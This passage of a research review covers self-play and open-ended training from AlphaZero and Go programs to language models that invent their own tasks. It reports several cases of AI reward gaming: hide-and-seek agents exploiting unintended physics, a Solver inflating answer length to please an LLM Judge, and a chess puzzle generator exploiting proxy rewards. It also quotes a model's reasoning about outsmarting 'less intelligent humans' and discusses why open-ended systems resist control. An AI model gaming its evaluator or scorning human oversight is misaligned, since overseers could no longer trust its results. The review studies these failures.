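A probe doesn't show whether the network uses a concept. The activations may encode something else that usually accompanies the concept, or the concept may not affect which move the network chooses. Researchers could test this by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the move changes, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in a real game.

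Everything the network calculates comes from the board, so a sufficiently complicated probe could work out many concepts by itself. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with a probe applied directly to the board. They also checked that their probes couldn't predict random numbers.

A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. The network may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't capture, or spread it over more activations than the penalty allows. Accuracy for threats peaked in the early layers and then fell sharply. Later layers may have discarded the information after using it, or encoded it in a more complicated way.

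McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. The probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will examine the next move anyway, but AlphaZero's network seems to take it into account.

### Two routes through the openings

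McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's choice of first move with five centuries of human games. They measured variety by entropy, in bits, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally likely moves and 2 bits to four. Recorded human games from before 1800 had an entropy of 0.33 bits, or about 1.3 equally likely moves, because almost everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero's choices instead narrowed during training, from all 20 legal moves being about equally likely, or 4.32 bits, to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, or about seven or eight moves.

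The contrast arises partly because AlphaZero's network started with random weights, and so had no bias toward any opening, while people learned from teachers and traditions. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on weaker moves. The human record also has only 135 games from before 1800.

Separate training runs sometimes settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black's usual third move is to attack White's bishop with a pawn. In the Berlin defence, Black instead brings out a knight to attack White's central pawn. These are the probabilities that four trained networks gave the two moves:

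| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn attacks bishop | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Berlin defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

Human players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik used it successfully at the highest level. Judging by all four runs, it is likely that the moves are about equally good and that chance in training decided between them. Someone who had seen only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero had proved the old view wrong.

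### Finding concepts that people hadn't named

A probe needs someone to define the concept first, so it can't find an idea that nobody has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's plans instead. They looked for positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably picked up something there that was hard to learn.

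In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred line and a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as in a linear probe. Among the vectors that met these conditions, the method chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, so that it relied on few activations. (A vector of zeros would meet the conditions as written, so a usable version also needs some minimum difference between the two lines.) The vector then represents something that the good plan has more of than the bad ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

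Many of these vectors described a familiar idea or a peculiarity of one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was *teachability*. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

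The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if combinations of activation patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than combinations of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

This tests which patterns occur in human games, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky to calculate in limited time. Both sets of patterns also come from AlphaZero's network, which may represent games like its own in more detail than human games.

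### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to people. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results don't identify the players:

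| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached immediately. The detour makes Black advance a pawn in front of the king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gets the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. For another concept, valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

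Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too low, because eight gains, three ties and two declines can't average 0.85 unless they vary enough to give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be hard to attribute to luck alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

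The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests, so the later ones weren't deliberately easier, but the grandmasters may have learned simply to distrust the natural move and look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with their student networks but not with people, so the human results show that grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves but don't establish that they learned these particular concepts.

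### Seventy-one years of professional Go

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used game records to analyse a far larger sample of more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. In every position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

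The quality of professional Go play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the public release of strong programs. The analysis adjusted for differences between players, so the rise wasn't just due to stronger professionals replacing weaker ones. It didn't include data on which players trained with a program, but few other explanations would fit such a sudden rise after decades of little change.

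Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games. After 2016, these new moves began to come earlier in the game, and they improved more than other moves did. Before then, a new move scored on average 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points.

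KataGo is an imperfect judge, as the cyclic attacks show, but professionals rarely play the kind of position those attacks rely on. A more important concern is that players could raise their scores simply by memorising what programs play. Shin and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
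- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left all earlier sequences, but quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 computer moves to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied computer sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

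These checks rule out the simplest kind of copying, repeating whole sequences from a computer, but players may still have memorised smaller patterns. A standard sequence in one corner can appear in thousands of games that differ everywhere else, and a move that isn't KataGo's first choice could be another program's first choice. Improved play after an opponent's unexpected replies is the best sign of understanding, because players then have to judge for themselves which pattern applies.

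### Has play become more uniform?

Programs can give people new ideas and still make their games more alike. Novelty and uniformity can both rise if everyone adopts the same new pattern, because their games then differ more from earlier games but less from others of the same period.

Several studies suggest that this has happened in Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise from 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. It suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions and passing them on. But agreement with a strong program would also rise if people were finding good moves by themselves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* tracks the variety of opening moves over several centuries. Cerioli and colleagues cite it as evidence that professional openings changed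 fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. They also cite a 2025 study by Choi and others that found players converging on fewer patterns.

Frisoni and colleagues surveyed chess experts, and 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the variety of playing styles. All the experts thought surprise still mattered in games between people. Such opinions are weaker evidence than game records, and experts who remember the distinctive champions of the past may underestimate how similar ordinary players' games were then.

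Cerioli and colleagues studied a broader feature of Go, which they call strategic tension. They treat groups of stones and disputed areas as nodes in a network. They find the links between them by adding a stone at random and checking which groups and areas KataGo then expects to change hands together. Tension is high when many groups and areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several fights.

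In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. By this measure, modern professionals are close to Leela Zero. The measure covers the first 200 moves, well beyond any opening players could have memorised, so the rise is some evidence that people changed how they play and didn't just copy openings.

However, the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals and seem unlikely to have changed how professionals played. The sample is also small, with about 150 games per four-year period. And higher tension doesn't in itself mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than professionals' games.

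### Unforeseen by whom?

The designers of these programs wanted them to find strong moves but didn't choose which ones. AlphaGo started by imitating people, who almost never play anything like move 37. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must therefore have learned the move's value through self-play. A second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might never have explored such moves.

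Experts didn't foresee the ideas either, but they could often understand them quickly. Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see how move 37 worked with the black stones already on the board. The grandmasters in the teaching study recognised many elements of AlphaZero's plans, such as provoking a pawn to advance, but not always the way it combined them. Schut and colleagues suspect that human principles, such as getting the king to safety early, make players dismiss some plans too soon. People had long known the Berlin defence but underrated it.

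In principle, the rules of chess and Go determine which moves are best, so an unlimited search would find all of them. Predicting what a particular program will learn is a different problem. The four AlphaZero networks had the same rules and training method and differed only in their random numbers. Someone who knew everything except those numbers might have guessed that each network would settle on a sound reply to the Ruy Lopez, but not which reply.

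## Experiments beyond board games: systems that also invent tasks

AlphaZero can vary its opponents and starting positions, but it always plays the same game. Researchers have also built systems that generate other parts of their own training, such as physical obstacles, computer programs or written questions. For these systems, a new objective can be a new task as well as a new opponent. Some also need a different way to measure success. An essay's quality isn't settled by rules, as the winner of a chess or Go game is, so something else has to judge it.

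### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build bases and armies in real time, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. A player who loses every building loses the game. Different kinds of army beat one another much like rock, paper and scissors, so self-play can easily cycle through the same strategies.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, a population whose members have different objectives. Twelve agents learned at once, four for each of the game's three races (sides with different units and buildings):

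- One *main agent* trained to beat everyone. It played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against all the saved players in the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat.
- One *main exploiter* trained to beat the current main agents. If it won too rarely to learn much, it practised on their earlier versions.
- Two *league exploiters* trained against all the saved players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

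DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws and don't try to become good all-round players themselves. A main exploiter looks for flaws in its opponent, as the adversaries that attacked KataGo did, but its opponent keeps learning.

When an agent played a saved opponent, the program usually picked that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against the opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. PSRO would instead typically weight them by the population's equilibrium, which is the same whichever agent is training.

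In smaller experiments with one map and one race, the researchers measured each part's contribution. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The relative performance of the whole league rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. That measure tends to favour larger populations, so the main agents' ratings are better evidence that the exploiters improved training.

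A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
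| Half current, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play scored within 21 Elo points of the best method, but its agents were much worse at retaining the ability to beat their predecessors. A rising Elo curve, like AlphaGo Zero's, could hide the same problem.

Removing human data lowered AlphaStar's rating far more than removing any kind of opponent. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games. During later training it was penalized for departing from human play and sometimes rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human game. In the smaller experiments, removing all use of human data reduced the rating from 1,540 to 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to use ground units is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The league generated its own opponents, but much of the variety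 in how they played came from people, whereas AlphaZero needed no human data in chess or Go.

After 44 days of training, which produced almost 900 saved players, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The league's equilibrium gave little weight to old players, which suggests that training wasn't cycling. But AlphaStar played anonymously online, so people had little chance to study it and prepare an attack, as Pelrine did against KataGo. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz still saw weaknesses in its play.

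The exploiters probably missed some weaknesses too. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue particular goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. This fits the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, where every adversary inherited its predecessor's weights and found another kind of ring. AlphaStar avoided some of that repetition by regularly resetting its exploiters to the network trained to imitate people.

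### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the agents could also rearrange the playing area. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, at every step, the hiders scored +1 if they were all out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

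Self-play produced six stages:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
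6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

The OpenAI researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride boxes, which the researchers call surfing, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. An agent on top of a box could grab it and push, and the box moved too.

Exact rules determine who won, but they don't guarantee that the winning strategy is one the designers had in mind. The surfing seekers really did see the hiders, so they were scored correctly, but they used a move that the designers hadn't realized the physics allowed. KataGo's passing trick was similar, because the computer rules counted stray stones in a way that most human players wouldn't.

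The number of stages also depended on the set-up. The agents never reached the fourth stage when each training update used a quarter as much data, and they went through fewer stages when the layouts were less varied. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how agents moved and locked objects. These measurements show that behaviour changed, but they don't test whether the final seekers would still beat every earlier kind of hider.

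On other tasks, which tested abilities such as navigation and construction, agents that had played hide-and-seek sometimes learned faster or did better than untrained ones, but the differences were modest.

### Programs evolved against their predecessors

Core War is a game from 1984 in which short programs, called warriors, fight inside a simulated computer. A warrior wins by crashing the others and being the last one running. It can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself or search the memory for enemies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model only to write and alter warriors, and kept those that fought best in the simulator.

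In each round, the method evolves a new warrior to defeat all the previous rounds' winners in a shared arena. Unlike PSRO, it doesn't calculate an equilibrium. Within each round, it sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best of each type. A warrior that fights poorly can therefore survive if it does something unusual, and a later change may make it strong.

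Warriors from a single round were specialists. As a group, they beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but each one alone beat only about 28%. With more rounds, individual warriors did better against human-written warriors they had not met in training. Keeping old opponents therefore improved general strength in Core War, as well as preventing cycles.

Kumar and colleagues also found that separate runs produced warriors that behaved increasingly alike. This fits the spinning top hypothesis, which predicts less variety of style among strong agents, although warriors that behave alike could still beat one another in cycles. The method may also limit how much later warriors change. If every predecessor counts equally, the newest is one of ten opponents after ten rounds and one of a hundred after a hundred, so each new objective differs less from the one before.

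### Language models that play games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small card game) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. As in AlphaZero, the rules stayed fixed and the opponent improved with the learner. But the researchers wanted to improve the model's general reasoning, so they tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

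Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5%. It reached 39.7% when it instead imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model. Training the original model on Kuhn poker alone raised its average to 43.4%, so most of the gain didn't require a variety of games. Models that already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 2.0 points and a DeepSeek model by 1.4. The large gains may therefore come partly from abilities that ordinary further training would also bring out.

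Training against a fixed opponent helped less. The researchers report these win rates as evidence that the model had learned to exploit a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, while self-play kept providing a challenge:

| Training step | Against Gemini | Self-play, against its version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The win rates alone don't establish this. A model that was improving would also win more often against Gemini, and a model cycling through the same strategies could stay near 50% against its recent self. The lower scores on the reasoning questions are better evidence that the model learned less from the fixed opponent.

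Self-play also caused the model's written reasoning to shrink from about 2,000 characters to almost none when training did not correct for the side being played. Liu and colleagues call this failure "thinking collapse". Their correction subtracts the average result for each game and side before training. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, who averages −0.3. With this correction, the model gets less credit for the advantage of moving first, and its reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

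### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model invents programming exercises and solves them. Each exercise contains a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. If the missing part is the program, the exercise uses several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. A Python interpreter runs the code to produce the correct output and check the answers. People chose the three types of exercise, but the only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

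The model earns 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for inventing an exercise depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

- if s is 0 or 1, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − s

An exercise gets a reward of 0.875 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.125 if seven do. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest exercise that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Exercises that the model always or never solves get no reward, for the same reason that a chess program learns very little from a much weaker or stronger opponent.

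*Absolute Zero* started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code and raised its average scores from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. The combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. But that earlier model had started from a general version of the same language model, and from that version *Absolute Zero* reached 46.8%, against the earlier model's 48.6%. Its lead therefore depended on the starting model as well as the invented exercises.

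Learning to invent exercises contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers trained the model only on solving them, the average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. It fell further, to 43.8%, when the model no longer saw earlier exercises, which had helped it make new ones different. As with AlphaZero's stored positions, varied practice seems to have mattered more than the exact rule for choosing it.

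The checker was almost as dependable as the rules of a board game, but it ran each program only twice to check that the result didn't vary, so an unpredictable program could pass if both runs happened to agree. It also assessed only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In one example, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need human oversight.

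### When another model is the judge

Running code can't settle whether a plan or a summary is good. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a language model as the judge instead. Three copies of the same model have different roles:

1. The *Challenger* reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question or a plan to produce.
2. The *Judge* reads the article and writes a list of criteria for a good answer.
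3. The *Solver*, which isn't given the article, searches for information and answers the task.
4. The Judge checks the answer against its criteria.

The researchers train the Challenger, then the Solver, and repeat this three times. The Judge's weights never change. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets half the criteria on average, and the difficulty part of that reward is zero when the Solver meets all or none of them.

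On eight sets of open-ended tasks, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights improved by 5.4 to 10.4 points. They scored about as well as versions trained on roughly 9,000 tasks selected by people. Kwan and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what it depended on. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B after three rounds:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
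| Full method | 43.1 |
| Challenger frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| No checks on the Challenger's tasks | 37.4 |
| No penalty for long answers | 32.8 |

When *SCOPE* froze its Challenger, a separate network from the Solver, the tasks became too easy, and the Solver's average score on them rose to 0.71. Training the task-writer made little difference in *Absolute Zero*, but there the same network wrote and solved the exercises, so its exercises could still change as it learned to solve them.

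The last two rows show two ways of gaming the Judge. Without checks on whether a task concerned the article, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that still earned a good difficulty score. Without a length penalty, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, because the Judge tended to rate them higher. The Solver eventually cut its reasoning short to leave more room for the answer, and training collapsed. Both versions had performed about as well as the full method for two rounds, so a short experiment might not have revealed the problem.

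When *SCOPE*'s Judge overrates a long answer, the Solver receives a high score, and further training makes the error more common. By contrast, more training could correct KataGo's blunders with rings of stones, because those games still counted as losses under the rules of Go.

A more capable judge helps mainly if it writes better criteria. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model's criteria often left out specific facts and almost any relevant answer could meet them. Varying the size of the model that only checked answers against the criteria, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, changed the average by at most 0.7 points.

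*Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the judge's weights fixed but updates its criteria throughout training. The judge compares several answers to the same task and adds criteria for good features it had missed and for tricks that earn undeserved credit. This resembles adding newly discovered ring attacks to KataGo's training positions, except that here the judge itself has to notice the trick. The method also shows the task-writing model different combinations of earlier tasks, because otherwise its new tasks kept returning to the same topic.

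Language models also scored the final tests of *SCOPE*. They were different from the model that acted as Judge during training, which makes the results more credible, but they may share some of its biases. Shared biases are a harder way to explain the improvement of 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions. Those questions have known answers, so a longer or more polished response is less likely to earn undeserved credit.

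## Conceptual arguments: whether a fixed game is open-ended, and whether its results can be foreseen

Researchers disagree about whether training in a fixed game counts as open-ended. AlphaZero's task never changes, while some language-model systems change theirs as they learn by writing new exercises for themselves. Some researchers also argue that open-ended systems are unusually hard to predict and control, so the definition affects which systems this warning covers.

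In chess and Go programs, the rules and final goal are fixed, training generates new objectives along the way, and nobody knows in advance how the finished agents will play. These three claims are easy to confuse, but none implies another. For example, self-play in rock-paper-scissors produces a new objective every round, but anyone can predict the whole sequence. Nobody foresaw that an adversary would beat KataGo by capturing rings of stones, even though it trained only against opponents that people had picked.

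### A sequence of objectives

Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play open-ended because it "poses and masters a sequence of objectives" instead of optimising one specified in advance. They argue that learning algorithms are already outstanding at optimising a given objective, but that in games with many agents it often isn't clear which objective to choose. Self-play generates its own objectives, which is a good reason to distinguish it from training on a fixed one.

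This description gives little indication of where the sequence leads, since self-play that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also masters one objective after another. In a game that is transitive in Balduzzi and colleagues' strict sense, every opponent poses the same problem, and new opponents only divide it into manageable steps. The objectives differ substantively when agents beat one another in cycles, and for those games Balduzzi and colleagues set a further goal of growing the gamescape. Results among elite human chess players are largely transitive, so at that level self-play may be closer to a good training schedule than to a source of new problems.

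### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by its effect on an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be scientific papers, aircraft designs or Go agents. An observer studies the first t of them and then predicts artifact number T. The prediction error is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both of these conditions:

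- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who stops studying will always find something harder to predict later on, while one who keeps studying gets better at predicting what comes next. Suppose a Go expert studies successive versions of a program and tries to predict their moves. These invented figures give the share of moves the expert gets wrong:

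| Versions studied | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 1 and 2 | – | 50% | 60% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | – | – | 50% |

The errors increase along each row, which is novelty, and decrease down each column, which is learnability. A television showing random noise fails the test because the viewer soon has nothing left to learn about the noise. One that switches between unrelated channels also fails, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Self-play in rock-paper-scissors fails too, because nothing in it is surprising after the first cycle.

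Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. Its training produced agents that won with moves that seemed improbable to professionals, and people could learn from these agents. For the claim about learning, Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues' study of professional games, but that study measured the quality of professionals' moves, not their results against AlphaGo or their ability to predict it. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess solutions had to predict its moves, but they studied a finished program. A direct test would show players each version in order and measure how well they predicted the next.

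Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows perfect Go strategy and predicts how each version of AlphaZero will score against it, so the oracle never sees anything novel. An average player finds the program novel early in training, but eventually can't learn from its strange style. The same training run can therefore be open-ended for an expert but not for a beginner. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat human observers as the most important.

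Strictly, an open-ended system must keep producing novelty forever, but Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. One example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. Go programs are presumably another example, since their play can't keep getting stronger and more unusual indefinitely.

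Zhu and Van Roy (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that novelty and learnability don't guarantee improvement. A Go program that kept finding new ways to lose, each building on the last, could satisfy both conditions. They instead ask how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep improving so that this amount grows in proportion to time.

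Their example resembles an endless row of switches, each of which adds or subtracts an unknown amount of reward. Only about one switch in six helps. The agent can always gain by testing more switches, and each gain requires new information.

They also prove that an agent choosing repeatedly from a finite set of options is never in an open-ended environment, because a limited amount of information is enough to identify any option. If each complete strategy for tic-tac-toe counts as an option, about 1,900 bits can identify any of the roughly 10⁵⁶⁷. Go with a ban on repeated positions also has a finite number of strategies, though far too many for the limit to matter in practice. The proof concerns single choices with unknown rewards, but AlphaZero knows the rules of Go from the start and, with unlimited computing power, could work out the best moves without further information. A definition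 based on missing information therefore leaves out much of what makes Go difficult.

### Unending invention

Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in computers, usually set a higher standard. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) take as their model biological evolution, which has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years in a single run. A program that searches for new ways to walk or new routes through a maze, by comparison, soon runs out of interesting discoveries. They argue that the highest level of open-endedness requires new problems as well as new solutions. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of survival that also made giraffes possible.

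On this view, exploring a space of possibilities is different from enlarging it. Each new Go agent gives the next one an opponent to beat, but the problem is still how to win at Go. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes intelligence as closed-ended when its task, vocabulary, objective and means of checking answers are all fixed in advance. AlphaZero fits that description if its vocabulary is the set of legal moves. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise distinguishes following many paths through a predefined space from changing the rules that determine which paths exist.

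Stanley and colleagues list four conditions for open-ended evolution that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014. Individuals must meet some nontrivial standard before they reproduce, new individuals must create new ways to meet it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their potential complexity must be unlimited. AlphaGo Zero came close to meeting the first two. A new network had to beat the current one in a test match to replace it, and then became the one the next network had to beat. But the networks had no control over which opponents they played, and the sizes of the network and the board were fixed.

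A fixed game can yield much more than its designers put in. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) credits self-play in Go, shogi and chess with discovering complexity that nobody supplied directly, within the limits of the rules. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) offers a definition that might suit such games better, measuring progress by whether a smaller set of reusable parts can form more varied and deeper combinations. AlphaZero's chess plans often combined familiar elements in ways grandmasters didn't expect, but that alone doesn't show that its set of parts was shrinking.

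A larger space doesn't guarantee invention either. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) argues for algorithms that keep inventing new environments for their agents, and POET does this with obstacle courses. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can cross every kind of terrain it can generate. Stanley and colleagues describe another system, in which mazes evolve together with the robots that solve them. They suggest that it might produce mazes the size of the solar system after a billion years, but they aren't sure that even this would count as open-ended.

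Every computer is finite, so finiteness can't be the whole objection to calling Go open-ended. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that no individual physical system can be an unlimited source of novelty, so any unlimited supply would have to come from outside it. It is more useful to ask how soon a system runs out of interesting discoveries. Stanley and colleagues themselves treat open-endedness as a matter of degree.

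Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the fixed goal altogether. They gave 13 AI coding agents control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with instructions that described the agents as curious and easily bored but assigned no task. The agents built towers, made up sports and set themselves challenges, and some discovered a useful technique that the island's designers hadn't known was possible. However, the goals one agent chose for itself became rather repetitive, and it spent most of its second 15 hours laying out a different pattern of blocks each hour.

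### Why open-ended systems may be hard to control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward matches the goal almost directly, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about what conditions will lead to something good. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who have desires of their own and invented birth control. Designing an open-ended search resembles regulating an economy, and tighter control may prevent the discoveries that make the search worthwhile.

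Go programs are a poor test of this argument because their designers wanted agents that win and could reward winning itself. The chess puzzle generator is a better test because its designers wanted creative puzzles but had to reward substitutes for creativity, which the network learned to exploit.

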